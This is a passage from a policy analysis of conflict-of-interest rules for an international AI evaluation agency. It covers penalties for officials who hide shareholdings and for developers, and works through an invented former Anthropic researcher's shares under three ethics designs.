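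Without criminal powers, the agency could still do several things to someone who hid shares:

- dismiss them, publish the finding and bar them from future work
- require them, under their employment contract, to hand over any profit they made on the shares while in office
- ask a national government to investigate possible insider trading
- have a new panel repeat any decision they took part in

Dismissal is a weak threat to the very rich, and the repayment clause would address that. The agency would probably need an arbitration agreement that national courts would enforce, and it could recover losses the official had avoided only if the contract covered them too. Repeating the decision would matter most to the public, although it could punish a developer that had done nothing wrong. The agency should let an approved model stay on sale during the second review unless there was an urgent safety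 concern.

Member states could also agree to make serious violations a crime. The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention already requires its members to criminalize bribery of officials at international organizations. Extending that approach to hidden shareholdings would take years to negotiate, so the agency couldn't depend on it at first.

Penalties for developers are easier to impose, but they need to be large enough to matter. SB 315 caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, trivial amounts for a company worth over a trillion dollars. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no Illinois authority has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit reports. An international agency should give its ethics office full access to the names and conflicts of everyone who works on an evaluation. A developer that helped an evaluator hide equity could lose the approval it had gained.

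### One candidate under three designs

Suppose Marta Lind, an invented researcher, leaves Anthropic in January 2027 and applies to lead an agency's evaluations. She owns 60,000 Anthropic shares, worth about $5 million at the offer price. She can sell 6,000 of them now, 21,000 after the company reports its 2026 results and 33,000 later in 2027. She forfeits her unvested RSUs when she resigns. Her husband works at Google and receives Alphabet stock every quarter. The agency tests four models a year from each of five developers, including Anthropic and Google.

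| | Ban for everyone | Rules that tighten with the role | Disclosure and recusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When can she start? | Late 2027, if her husband's unvested stock is exempt | January, but only to train staff and answer questions | January, in the full post |
| What happens to her shares? | She sells them all before starting | She sells each batch as it becomes free | She keeps them |
| How many of the 20 reports could she work on in 2027? | Almost none | Almost none | 12 at most |
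| How many in 2028? | 16 | 16 | 12 at most |
| Could she write industry-wide standards in 2028? | Yes | Yes | No |

Her husband's job causes problems under all three designs. A literal ban would cover his unvested stock, which he can't sell, so the agency would have to reject her or make an exception. In the table, both strict designs exempt the unvested stock, require him to sell his shares as they vest, and keep her out of Google's four reports. The exemption would still leave her with a small conflict in the other reports, because Google competes with every other developer.

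Disclosure and recusal would give the agency more of her time in 2027 but less in 2028, because she would still have to avoid Anthropic's and Google's reports. Her impartiality on the other 12 reports would also be in doubt, since she would gain about $50,000 if a bad result for OpenAI raised Anthropic's share price by 1%. A recusal rule that covered rivals could leave her with no reports to work on.

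The two strict designs would differ mainly in 2027. Under the role-based rules, Lind could spend most of the year teaching inspectors how to read training logs while she sold her shares. She would give up any later rise in the share price and might owe more than $1 million in tax. If she decided this was too much, the agency could still call her as a witness when it needed to understand how Anthropic trained a model.
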